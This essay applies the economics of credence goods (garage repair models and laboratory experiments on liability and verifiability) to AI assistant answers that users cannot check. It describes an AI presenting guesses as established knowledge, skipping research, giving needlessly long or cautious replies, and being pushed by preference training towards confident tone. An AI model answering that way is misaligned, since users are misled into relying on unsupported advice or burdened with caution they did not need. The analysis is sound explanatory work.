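# Honest AI answers that the user cannot check: lessons from the economics of credence goods

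## Credence goods, and which AI answers are credence goods

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer does not know which quality she needs and often cannot tell afterwards whether she got it. Medical treatment and car repair are the textbook cases, and economists have studied since the 1970s how sellers of such services cheat and what stops them. Many answers from AI assistants are also credence goods. Suppose a designer who is leaving an agency asks an assistant whether the non-compete clause in her contract is enforceable, and the assistant confidently says it is not. She takes a job with a competitor and the agency never sues. The clause may have been void, or it may have been enforceable and the agency decided a lawsuit was not worthwhile. She will never find out which, and she is equally happy with the answer in both cases.

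### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson first distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, which are hard to judge even after use. Repair services are a typical example.

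Karni returned to the idea decades later. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) trace the problem to two causes: the customer lacks the expertise to assess what she needs, and buying the diagnosis and the service together is cheaper than buying them separately. A driver who could get a cheap diagnosis from someone who sold no repairs would have little to fear from a mechanic's superior knowledge. An AI assistant also combines diagnosis and service, since the same model determines how much work a question needs and does that work.

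The term has since acquired two meanings, which Dulleck and colleagues distinguish. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needs but can observe the result. A driver doesn't know whether a rattle calls for a new filter or a new gearbox, but she knows whether the car runs. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot observe whether she got it, as with organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. Research on expert fraud mostly concerns the first kind, and "credence good" has that meaning from here on. AI answers fit it with one complication. The driver learns when a repair has failed, but the designer with the non-compete clause does not learn when her answer has, so her case partly fits the second meaning too.

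Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. An employment lawyer might spot a missing exception in the assistant's four paragraphs within a minute. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) makes this point about patients with medical training, citing a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is what one would expect if knowledge protects patients, but it is not a reliable measure of fraud, because doctors may be healthier or warier of surgery.

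People may not learn to recognise bad advice from a machine even after using it for a while. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, tested this online with 1,263 participants, who made estimates with the help of an algorithm. The participants could not verify the algorithm's quality, even after using it. An explanation of how it worked helped them notice its bias but made their decisions worse. Their decisions improved when the experimenters revealed the correct answer after every round, which in effect turned the advice into an experience good, but nobody can do this for the designer. The experiment used a narrow estimation task, not a chat assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about everyday questions.

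### Three frauds at the garage

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reduce the problem to a car that does not work. It needs either oil, a minor repair, or a new engine, a major one. The mechanic finds out which by examining the car, while the driver knows only the odds. A new engine gets the car running in either case. Oil does so only if the fault was minor. That leaves four combinations:

| | The car needs oil | The car needs a new engine |
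|---|---|---|
| The driver gets oil | Car works | Car does not work (undertreatment) |
| The driver gets a new engine | Car works (overtreatment) | Car works |

The driver is content in three of the four cases. She discovers both what she needed and what she got only in the case of undertreatment, where the service is too weak to solve the problem. In overtreatment, she gets a costlier service than the problem needs. The car runs, so she cannot tell this from an honest engine replacement. If oil costs the garage $50 and an engine $3,000, for example, then $2,950 of parts and labour has gone into her car without benefiting her.

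Overcharging is not in the table because it concerns the bill. For example, a mechanic adds oil, which is all the car needs, but charges for an engine. This wastes no parts and only moves money from the driver to the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the waste comes later, when drivers who remember the bill put off their next repair.

Whether a dishonest garage undertreats, overtreats or overcharges depends on what its customers can check. Suppose a customer never sees the work but pays only if the car runs. The garage earns nothing by undertreating her. If the car needs only oil, the garage will overcharge her by adding oil and billing for a new engine, which earns more than fitting one. If she asks for the old parts back, as people often advise, she can check what the mechanic replaced but not whether it needed replacing. A garage that earns more on engines than on oil will then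 overtreat her instead, by fitting an engine she doesn't need. Prices that make both jobs equally profitable remove this incentive, and the formal theory starts from this equal-profit condition.

### The same frauds in an answer

The idea of undertreatment applies easily to AI answers. The designer's question called for research into which jurisdiction's law governs the contract, what its courts have recently held, and whether her salary or seniority makes a difference. If the AI looks up none of this and answers from general patterns in its training data, it has undertreated her, like a mechanic who adds oil to a car that needs a new engine. Unlike the oil, though, a guess may turn out to be right. Some economic models of credence goods, including Darby and Karni's, allow for this by making success a matter of chance, with better service improving the odds.

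Overtreatment in an AI answer means needless length or caution. A tenant asks how much notice her one-page lease requires and gets nine paragraphs on tenancy law, with a recommendation to see a solicitor. She spends time reading the answer and may also pay a solicitor's fee. Like the driver with the new engine, she cannot tell whether she needed any of it.

Overcharging takes more translating, because most users pay no bill for a single answer. What they hand over is reliance. The designer acts on the reply and does not call a lawyer, and that is a reasonable price for a researched opinion and far too much for a guess. An answer that presents a guess as established knowledge therefore overcharges her. "Such clauses are often void, but I have not checked the law where you live" would have billed a guess as a guess. (Overcharging in the plain monetary sense exists as well, where a company bills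 for reasoning text that the customer never sees.)

A driver whose garage only overcharges her still gets a working car. In AI answers, overcharging often comes with undertreatment. The assistant presents a guess as knowledge when the question needed research, and the user trusts it and skips the check that might have exposed the error. The same combination occurs in the model that Dulleck and colleagues use, when a customer needs the expensive service, gets the cheap one and pays the expensive price. No other outcome in the model leaves her worse off, but she does notice that the service was insufficient. Chiu and Karni describe the typical customer as able to judge whether a service was sufficient, though not whether it was necessary. The designer can judge neither, so in her version of the table the customer is content in all four cells.

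### Which answers qualify

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, observe that users of an AI service can usually see its price, rough speed and interface, but may be unable to judge its reliability even after using it. How hard reliability is to judge depends a great deal on the task.

Code that comes with tests is an experience good for the inputs the tests cover and a credence good for the rest. The user can run the tests and see them pass, but tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a program that fails only in edge cases. If the same model wrote both the program and the tests, the user has to trust the tests too.

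A user has to take much less on trust when a proof is machine-checked. A small program checks every step against the rules of logic, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is not quite what the user meant to ask. A slightly wrong definition can make a hard theorem trivial, and a user who cannot read the formal language will not notice. She still needs an expert to check the statement and its definitions, but that means reading a few lines rather than a hundred pages of proof.

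Medical diagnosis is a classic credence good, and patients get worse feedback than car owners do. Most sore throats clear up whatever the doctor or the AI assistant advised, so a recovery is poor evidence that the advice was right. A laboratory test can settle some cases later, but many patients never take one.

A probability forecast is a credence good for a user who asks only once, even if the user later sees the outcome. A "70% chance of rain" is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, so one outcome cannot settle whether it was correct. A user who records a few hundred forecasts and their outcomes can check whether the probabilities were accurate, which makes the forecasts experience goods for that user, provided that the outcomes come soon enough to be useful. The outcome of a forecast about pensions in 2060 will come too late to help anyone choose an adviser this year.

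When an AI summarizes a document that the user has not read, the only obstacle to checking the summary is time. She has the document, but reading it would take the hours she wanted to save, so she does not check. Page references make the summary's claims quicker to check, but they do little to help her find omissions, which are not visible in the summary itself.

How hard an answer is to check may also affect how good it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI systems have made rapid progress on those. When frontier agents had to produce whole research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This pattern may not extend to everyday questions, but if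 it does, users get the weakest answers where they are least able to notice. The rejections also show that open-ended work can be judged, but judging it took experts, and the designer turned to an assistant because she did not have one.

### Where the analogy strains

The mechanic who examines a car also profits from the repair. With an AI assistant, a company sells the service and a model gives the answers. The model is supposed to act on behalf of the user, who is the principal. It has no income to protect, so any tendency towards low-effort or flattering answers has to come from how the company trained and instructed it. This can work in the user's favour. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) treats language models as experts whose advice consumers cannot adequately evaluate, and points out that a business using such a model can write down the model's objective and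 disclose it to customers, which a mechanic cannot do with his own motives. The nearest equivalent to asking whether a mechanic gains by cheating is asking whether cheating earned the model a higher score in training.

The theory of credence goods also assumes a price for each service, but many users of AI assistants pay a flat monthly fee or nothing at all. Under a flat fee, a carefully researched answer brings in no more money than a quick guess and uses more computing power. Taken alone, that favours undertreatment. Business customers who pay by the token, the fragment of a word in which models process text, instead risk overtreatment, like the customers of a mechanic who sells too many engines. Neither incentive operates alone, since a subscriber who catches enough bad answers will cancel, but with credence goods she may not catch them.

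A more serious problem for the analogy concerns what the expert knows. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model the diagnosis is always correct, so a mechanic who supplies the wrong repair does it knowingly. They mention experts of differing ability in a footnote but set them aside as a problem less specific to credence goods. That is hard to accept for language models, because a language model may be wrong about the non-compete clause simply because its training data stopped before a recent ruling. The designer cannot distinguish such ignorance from dishonesty, and better incentives can cure only the dishonesty. In an intermediate case, the language model's internal workings may carry information that an answer is shaky while the text sounds certain. "Dishonest" then seems a fair word for the answer, whether or not machines can have intentions, because the text misreports information the model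 has.

The last difference is scale. A mechanic can size up each customer and cheat the ones who seem naive, but Zhang and colleagues note that an AI platform may not tailor its service to individuals in the same way. One model serves millions of people, so a mistake about non-compete clauses can reach every employee who asks. Scale also makes checking easier. A researcher can ask a model ten thousand legal questions with known answers and count the errors, whereas testing a garage with ten thousand broken cars would be too expensive. An answer that is a credence good for each user can therefore become closer to an experience good for an auditor, at least on the kinds of question for which the auditor has the answers.

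### Preference-based training, reward models and calibration

The pull towards cheating may come from how language models are trained. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Preference-based training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. A rater, who may be a person or another model, typically sees a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. This method can teach qualities that nobody knows how to write a test for, such as tact or clarity. It also puts the rater in the position of the customer at the garage. A rater with five minutes and no knowledge of employment law has to compare two replies about a non-compete clause on the features she can see. Whether raters in that position favour confident guesses is an empirical question.

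Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the standard formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the rater prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model is trained only on which answer raters chose, with no separate record of which was true. If raters lean even slightly towards a confident tone on questions they cannot check, the scores will include a small bonus for that tone, and training can then push the assistant towards it on every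 question. For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the rater with a test or a proof checker, but no such test exists for the designer's question.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. If only 50% of them are true, the model is overconfident, which corresponds to overcharging by the garage. A calibrated model can still be useless. On a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a model that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore often use a measure that also rewards knowledge, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). A lower score is better. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7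 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 95% gives a higher one, 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. But computing the penalty requires knowing the outcome, which neither the rater nor the designer knows. Nor can the designer infer calibration from the one answer she receives, because "I am 90% sure" reads the same whether such claims are true 90% or 60% of the time.

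## When prices alone make an expert honest

A driver cannot judge a mechanic's diagnosis, but she can read his price list and work out what he would gain by lying to her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built their 2006 model on that observation and showed that, under a short list of assumptions, a mechanic who cares only about money will choose prices that leave him nothing to gain from lying. He does so because customers who can see that he profits from cheating will pay him less or stay away.

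### The model

The car again needs either oil, the cheap repair, or a new engine, the expensive one. Let h be the probability that it needs the engine. Oil costs the mechanic c and an engine costs him C. A working car is worth v to the driver and a broken one is worth nothing. Events then run in this order:

1. The mechanic posts a price for each repair.
2. The driver sees the prices and decides whether to bring in the car. If she does, the diagnosis costs her d, which includes her time and trouble.
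3. The mechanic examines the car and learns what is wrong.
4. He recommends one of the two repairs.
5. The driver accepts or refuses.
6. If she accepts, he carries out a repair, which may differ from the one he recommended, and charges for the one he recommended.

The result depends mainly on four assumptions. Homogeneity means that all drivers have the same h and the same v. Commitment means that a driver who has heard the recommendation must go ahead with it, so step 5 disappears. This is a simplification for jobs where diagnosis involves much of the repair work, such as taking a transmission apart, after which drivers don't want to have it reassembled and go to another garage. Liability means that the mechanic cannot do the cheap repair when the car needs the expensive one. Verifiability means that he cannot charge for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

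The central result, Proposition 1, is that if homogeneity and commitment hold, together with either liability or verifiability, then "market institutions solve the fraudulent expert problem at no cost." Every driver gets the repair she needs, even from a garage with no competitors. Competition only changes who gets the surplus. A lone garage keeps all of it, while two or more garages undercut each other until it goes to the drivers.

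Each safeguard produces honesty through a different kind of price list. Under verifiability, the mechanic cannot overcharge, but he can still choose the wrong repair, and he will choose whichever has the larger mark-up (price minus cost). If engines have a larger mark-up than oil, every car gets an engine. He loses his reason to ignore his own diagnosis only when the mark-ups are equal.

The driver can do the same calculation, so the cost of cheating falls on the mechanic. If his mark-up is higher on engines, she will pay at most v − d, and he keeps v − d − C. If it is higher on oil, she expects a working car only with probability 1 − h, and he keeps (1 − h)v − d − c. Equal mark-ups let him keep v − d − c − h(C − c), which exceeds either amount by what the wrong repairs would have wasted.

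Under liability without verifiability, the mechanic will always bill for the more expensive repair. Drivers expect this and look only at the higher price, so the garage in effect charges one price for every repair. A lone garage sets that price at v − d, and competing garages set it at the average cost, c + h(C − c). Overcharging disappears because there is no lower price that the driver should have paid.

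A uniform price keeps an expert honest only if the expert is also liable for fixing the problem. A mechanic who earns the same fee for every car and need not fix any of them will just add oil, even when a car needs an expensive repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of American health maintenance organizations, which treat their members for a fixed sum per person. Patients complained of getting inexpensive treatment when they needed expensive treatment, and some of the organizations had sought, and sometimes received, relief from liability.

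When both safeguards hold, the expert's only remaining temptation is to overtreat. That temptation disappears if the mark-up on engines is no higher than the mark-up on oil, so the two mark-ups no longer have to be equal.

### A worked example

Dulleck and colleagues assigned numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and the chance of a serious problem is 0.5. The cheap service costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. Diagnosis is free, prices are whole numbers, and each buyer meets one seller. If they do not trade, each receives 1.6. Honest service costs 4 on average, so trade creates 10 − 4 = 6 for the pair, compared with 3.2 if they do not trade.

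Suppose first that neither safeguard holds. The seller will always supply the cheap service and charge the high price. The buyer's problem gets solved half the time, which is worth 5 to her, so she enters only if 5 minus the high price is at least 1.6. The high price can therefore be at most 3.4, which rounds down to 3. At 3, the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 he gets by staying out, so no trade takes place. Even at 3.4, he would earn only 1.4.

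Under liability, the buyer is certain to get her 10 and will pay up to 8. The seller charges 8, supplies whatever the problem needs at an average cost of 4, and earns 4. The buyer is left with 2.

Under verifiability, the seller can choose among three kinds of price list:

| More profitable service | What the seller supplies | Best price the buyer accepts | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Always the cheap service | 3 for the cheap service | 1 |
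| Expensive | Always the expensive service | 8 for the expensive service | 2 |
| Neither | The service the buyer needs | 6 and 10 | 4 |

The expert posts prices of 6 and 10. The buyer pays 8 on average and again gets 2. With both safeguards, prices of 7 and 9 or 8 and 8 would work equally well.

The verifiability result is fragile, however, because the buyer benefits only when the gap between the two prices is exactly right. With the low price fixed at 6, she expects to gain 2 if the high price is 10. If the high price is 9, the seller always supplies the cheap service, and she expects to lose 1. If it is 11, he always supplies the expensive service, and she again expects to lose 1.

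The collapse without safeguards also depends on the numbers chosen. If a solved problem were worth 12, buyers would accept a high price of 4 and sellers would earn 2. Trade would continue, but every serious problem would go unsolved. Everyday AI answers probably resemble this market more than the collapsed one. The designer with the non-compete clause cannot see what research the assistant did or hold anyone responsible for the result. But a quick answer is good enough for many of her questions, so she keeps asking.

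### What goes wrong when customers differ

Suppose some drivers are more likely than others to need a new engine, and they know it. A garage with no competitors and verifiable repairs can then profit from posting two price lists. One has equal mark-ups on oil and engines at fairly high prices, and it attracts drivers who probably need only oil. The other offers engines cheaply but without an honest diagnosis. High-risk drivers choose the second list, and some of them get engines they did not need. If drivers differ instead in how much they value a working car, the garage undertreats some of them. Competition removes both distortions because it leaves the garage no profit margin to adjust.

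Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, considered an expert who can tell customers apart but must post the same prices for everyone. Cheating then replaces price discrimination. If the posted prices suit customers who value a repair modestly, those who value it highly would pay less than they are willing to, and the expert can capture some of the difference by occasionally overcharging them. Fong predicts that experts will target customers who value the service highly or are costly to serve.

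### What goes wrong when customers can refuse

The assumption of commitment is hard to defend for AI answers, because users can ignore any advice they get. Without commitment, each safeguard weakens in a different way.

Under liability, a uniform price makes drivers who need oil subsidize drivers who need engines. With the costs from the example and several competing garages, every garage charges 4, and a diagnosis costs the driver another 0.5. A rival can offer oil alone for 3 and send engine cases elsewhere. Drivers try him first, so the other garages are left with engine jobs and have to raise their price to 6. Once competition has also pushed the price of oil down to 2, the average driver still pays 4 for the repair, but half the drivers pay for two diagnoses, so the average total rises from 4.50 to 4.75. This waste comes from duplicated diagnosis, even though no garage has lied, and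 it arises whenever a diagnosis costs less than (1 − h)(C − c), which is 2 here. If rules stop prices from adjusting in this way, overcharging can return, with garages inflating some bills and drivers seeking some second opinions.

Fong found a different inefficiency with a single expert who can also turn customers away after the diagnosis. Suppose that minor and major problems are equally likely, that fixing them is worth 4 and 10 to the customer, and that the repairs cost the expert 2 and 8. The customer will pay at most 7 for an unspecified repair. At that price the expert would refuse every major job, so no uniform price works. He instead charges 4 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one. Honesty about a minor problem earns him 2, while overcharging would earn him 8 if the customer agreed. To keep him honest, she must accept the expensive recommendation only a quarter of the time. He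 never cheats, but three-quarters of the major problems go unrepaired.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer held that, under verifiability, equal mark-ups would persist even without commitment. This works when competition keeps prices near cost, but *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains that it can fail with a single seller. At the earlier prices of 6 and 10, a buyer who learns that she needs the expensive service must pay 10 for something worth 10. She gains nothing by buying, so she will walk away if she can still collect her 1.6.

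The seller could lower both prices, but he may prefer to cheat. Suppose that only one buyer in ten has a serious problem. If buyers had to accept his recommendation, he could charge 8 and 12 and honestly earn 6 from each. Since they can refuse, the high price cannot exceed 8, and equal mark-ups then mean prices of 4 and 8 and a profit of 2. If he instead sells everyone the cheap service for 7, he earns 5. Buyers agree because the service works nine times in ten, so they expect to gain 2. *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets* (Fong, Liu and Wright, 2014) proves that when the customer can refuse and the expert is not liable, there are equilibria with fraudulent recommendations whatever the costs and probabilities. For some values, liability without verifiability gives the more efficient market.

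They also found that a few honest experts can make the others behave worse. When some experts are honest, customers are more willing to accept a recommendation, so an opportunist can charge more for a dishonest one. Liu (2011), in *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts*, reached a similar conclusion for markets with liability.

### An expert with nothing to gain either way

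Equal mark-ups make the mechanic indifferent between the right repair and the wrong one, rather than rewarding honesty. The model assumes that he then does the right repair and that everyone knows he will. Dulleck and Kerschbamer defend this assumption by noting that a little guilt about supplying the wrong repair would have the same effect. Without it, there are also equilibria in which drivers expect mistreatment from garages with equal mark-ups, though Dulleck and Kerschbamer find these implausible.

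A seller who earns the same from either service may not choose the right one. In the laboratory, verifiability helped far less than the theory predicts, and Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, trace this to differences in how sellers feel about their customers. At prices of 6 and 10, a spiteful or envious seller can leave a buyer's problem unsolved without losing money. Liability does not depend on the seller's goodwill, and at a uniform price of 8 he also has a financial reason to treat a minor problem correctly, since he earns 6 from the cheap service and only 2 from the expensive one.

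The same contrast appears if diagnosis takes effort that the customer cannot see, which the 2006 model leaves out. Suppose a proper examination costs the seller 1. With equal mark-ups he earns 4 whatever he recommends, so he does better to skip the examination and guess. Under liability with a uniform price, a seller who skips the examination has to supply the expensive service every time to be safe, which costs him 6. If he examines first, his average cost is 4 + 1 = 5, so he examines.

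An AI assistant's equivalent of diagnosis is working out how much research a question needs. If a researched answer and a guess get the same training score, the score gives the model no incentive to do the research. Whether it does will then depend on habits from the rest of its training, which may not include even a slight aversion to guessing.

### Costs the customer cannot see

A driver can recognize equal mark-ups only by knowing what each repair costs the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers know these costs. They call this "a very strong assumption" but adopt it because the earlier work they want to reproduce relies on it. *Why Don't People Trust Experts?* (Hilger 2016) drops the assumption and finds that mistreatment follows in a wide range of markets.

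For example, some sellers might have costs of 2 and 6, as before, and others costs of 3 and 5. The first kind is honest at prices of 6 and 10, and the second at 7 and 9, because each then earns 4 on either service. But a seller with costs of 3 and 5 can earn 5 by posting 6 and 10 and always supplying the expensive service. A seller with costs of 2 and 6 can also earn 5, by posting 7 and 9 and always supplying the cheap service. Each kind gains by copying the other's prices, so buyers can't trust either price list.

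Liability is also more robust when the expert's costs are hidden. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) models an expert whose cost for major repairs may be high or low and whose customers can refuse a repair. With liability alone, hiding the cost changes nothing, because an expert who overcharges never carries out the major repair to which that cost applies. Some major problems still go unrepaired, as in Fong's model. Adding verifiability gets more of them repaired, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the overtreatment it sometimes causes.

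Customers may also resist equal mark-ups because they look unfair. A garage that makes $500 on an engine would also have to make $500 on a fuse. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that most people would spread malicious gossip about such a garage, and that common experience suggests experts overtreat even where both safeguards seem to hold. They half-seriously recommend choosing an expert with a long queue. A fully booked mechanic cares about profit per hour, so if an engine takes ten times as long as a fuse, it can have ten times the mark-up without tempting him to sell engines customers don't need. The same prices would tempt him if he had idle hours.

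Charging for AI by the token works much like charging by the hour. It gives the provider little reason to do more or less than the user needs while its computers are fully used, but rewards overtreatment when they are idle. Few users know whether the computers are idle or what a careful answer costs to produce, and they know even less about which answers scored well in training. Erlei suggests that businesses disclose a model's objective, which would help with this last problem if users could confirm the disclosure.

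### The general condition

An expert loses nothing by reporting honestly when his profit does not depend on what he reports. Equal mark-ups meet this condition directly. A uniform price keeps the bill the same whatever the diagnosis, but some repairs still cost the expert more than others, so it also needs liability. A flat subscription to an AI assistant is a uniform price, usually without liability.

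The condition may not have to hold exactly. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which a salesperson recommends one of two products to a customer who may buy neither. When the salesperson's position was symmetric enough between the two products, recommendations were persuasive and customers were less likely to buy nothing. The worked example leaves less room for asymmetry, since changing a single price by 1 ruins the buyer's bargain.

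Scores stand in for pay when a language model is trained. If a rater scores "the clause is void" above "I don't know whether the clause is void", the confident answer has the larger mark-up. Scoring the two equally would remove the model's incentive to prefer the confident answer, but also its incentive to find out whether the clause is void.

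## Laboratory tests of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition

With the numbers in the worked example, liability or verifiability alone should be enough for every buyer to trade and have their problem solved. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students in the first large laboratory experiment on credence goods. Liability worked nearly as well as predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference.

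### The experiment

The students sat at computers in groups of eight, four as sellers and four as buyers, and kept their roles for 16 periods. Each period followed the worked example: the seller posted his prices, and the buyer decided whether to trade before the seller learned what she needed. At the end of the period, the buyer saw her earnings, from which she could work out which price she had paid and whether the service had solved her problem, but not whether a cheaper service would have solved it too. Four points were worth a euro, and participants earned 14 euros on average.

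Dulleck and colleagues turned each of four features on or off, giving 16 conditions. The software enforced liability and verifiability by blocking the choices they forbid. Without competition, the computer paired each buyer with a random seller. With competition, each buyer saw all four sellers' price lists and chose a seller, and one seller could serve all four buyers. In the reputation conditions, each seller kept the same identification number, so buyers could look up how a seller had treated them before, but not how that seller had treated others.

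### Liability against verifiability

These are the results without competition or reputation. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that got the cheap service. Overcharging is the share of buyers who needed and got the cheap service but paid the higher price.

| | No safeguard | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
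| Undertreatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Buyer's average earnings (points) | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Verifiability had no statistically significant effect on trade, efficiency or undertreatment. Liability's success is partly built into the experiment, because a seller who cannot undertreat leaves no problem unsolved. But verifiability also rules out one kind of fraud completely, and buyers were hardly better off with it. It still allows undertreatment, which saves the seller 4 points and costs the buyer 10.

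Buyers kept trading in the market with no safeguard, which had been predicted to collapse, even though they earned 1.00 on average and would have got 1.6 by staying out. They learned from experience, but slowly. They traded in the next period 57% of the time after a sufficient service and only 32% of the time after undertreatment. A buyer with a minor problem could not tell if a seller always supplied the cheap service, because it solved her problem. The designer with the non-compete clause is in that buyer's position every time, so she has no bad experience to make her more careful.

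The market also survived because many sellers were honest even when cheating was more profitable. With no safeguard, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in all 16 periods, while 29% always supplied the cheaper one. The 27% probably overstates their honesty a little, because at a trading rate of 45% a typical seller met only three or four serious problems, and some met fewer. This honesty mostly did not extend to the bill, where the overcharging rate was 88%. Sellers seem to have felt worse about leaving a problem unsolved than about charging too much for solving it. That is discouraging for AI answers if AI is meant to copy the scruples of human experts, because presenting a guess as knowledge is a form of overcharging.

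### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability works only if sellers post equal mark-ups, which they did about 4% of the time. About 95% of their price lists had a higher mark-up on the cheap service. The most popular list, which made up 38% of all lists under verifiability, was 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. It looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer each earn 4 from a minor problem and 2 from a serious one. But the seller's mark-up is 4 on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. The theoretically correct list, 6 and 10, gives him a mark-up of 4 on both services but leaves a buyer with a serious problem nothing.

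More equal mark-ups might not have helped much. The most common price list with equal mark-ups was 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which earns the seller 2 points either way. Sellers who posted it still gave the expensive service to 38% of the buyers who needed only the cheap one, which gained the seller nothing and wasted 4 points of the buyer's money each time.

Kerschbamer and colleagues explain this waste by how sellers feel about the buyer's earnings. At prices of 4 and 8, a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 if she gets the cheap service, three times as much as the seller. If he supplies the expensive service instead, she earns 2, the same as he does. With a serious problem, the expensive service again leaves both with 2, while the cheap one leaves her with a loss of 4. A seller's two choices at these prices therefore reveal something about his motives:

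| Seller's attitude | Supplies for a minor problem | Supplies for a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the buyer to do well | Cheap | Expensive |
| Dislikes unequal earnings | Expensive | Expensive |
| Wants the buyer to do badly | Expensive | Cheap |
| Likes unequal earnings | Cheap | Cheap |

A seller who cares only about his own money could fall into any row, because all the choices pay him the same. Kerschbamer and colleagues therefore also varied the price of the cheap service, so that acting on a preference cost the seller something. For example, if that price rises to 5, he earns 3 from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who still supplies the expensive service for a minor problem gives up a point to stop the buyer from earning more than he does.

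They ran this test in sessions with 128 subjects. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers behaved as the standard theory assumes, putting their own earnings first and the buyer's second. Most of the others wanted to increase total earnings or disliked inequality, and a minority were spiteful or competitive.

This mixture can explain why the market with no safeguard did better than predicted and the market with verifiability did worse. With no safeguard, the theory predicts that every seller will cheat as much as possible, so ill will cannot make the result worse, but kindness can improve it. A seller who values a point for the buyer at more than 40% of a point for himself will not take 10 points from her to save himself 4. With verifiability and equal mark-ups, the theory predicts perfect service, so ill will can only make the result worse.

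Under liability, a hostile seller has no cheap way to harm a buyer. If he overtreats a buyer whom he was going to charge the high price anyway, he spends 4 extra points and her earnings stay the same. Kindness may lead a seller to charge less, which would explain why overcharging under liability was 75% and not the predicted 100%, but this only moves gains from the seller to the buyer.

The buyers' behaviour probably mattered as well. Dulleck and colleagues note that undertreatment was the only one of the three frauds that buyers could detect, and that it left them with an actual loss. Buyers who hate losses or being cheated will avoid markets where undertreatment can happen and put up with overcharging they cannot see. A taste for fairness does not fully explain why the prices 6 and 8 were popular, since many sellers then undertreated. Some of them may have chosen those prices because they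 looked fair to buyers.

### Reputation and competition

Liability also mattered far more than anything the market could provide. This table gives the efficiency of all 16 conditions:

| | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

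In theory, reputation alone should change nothing. Everyone knows that period 16 is the last, so a selfish seller will cheat in it whatever he did before. He then has no reason to protect his reputation in period 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In the experiment, however, reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% and raised trade from 45% to 63% when there was no safeguard. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, and the gain in efficiency was not statistically significant.

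Only the sellers benefited. Their average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21, while buyers' earnings fell from 1.00 to 0.75, a drop that was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation can make customers too trusting. A buyer in this market knew only her own history with a seller, and much of it was uninformative because any service solves a minor problem.

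Competition lowered prices and raised trade, again without making the market more efficient. With no safeguard, trade rose from 45% to 73%. Undertreatment also rose, from 53% to 73%, but this increase was not statistically significant, and Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition did not change the overall level of fraud. Lower prices may explain why more trade did so little good. The average high price that buyers accepted fell from 7.28 to 5.73, which is less than the 6 it costs to supply the expensive service, so an honest seller charging 5.73 loses money on every serious problem.

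Under liability, by contrast, competition helped buyers. Almost all of them traded, and their average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Sellers undercut each other so far that they earned 1.23 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

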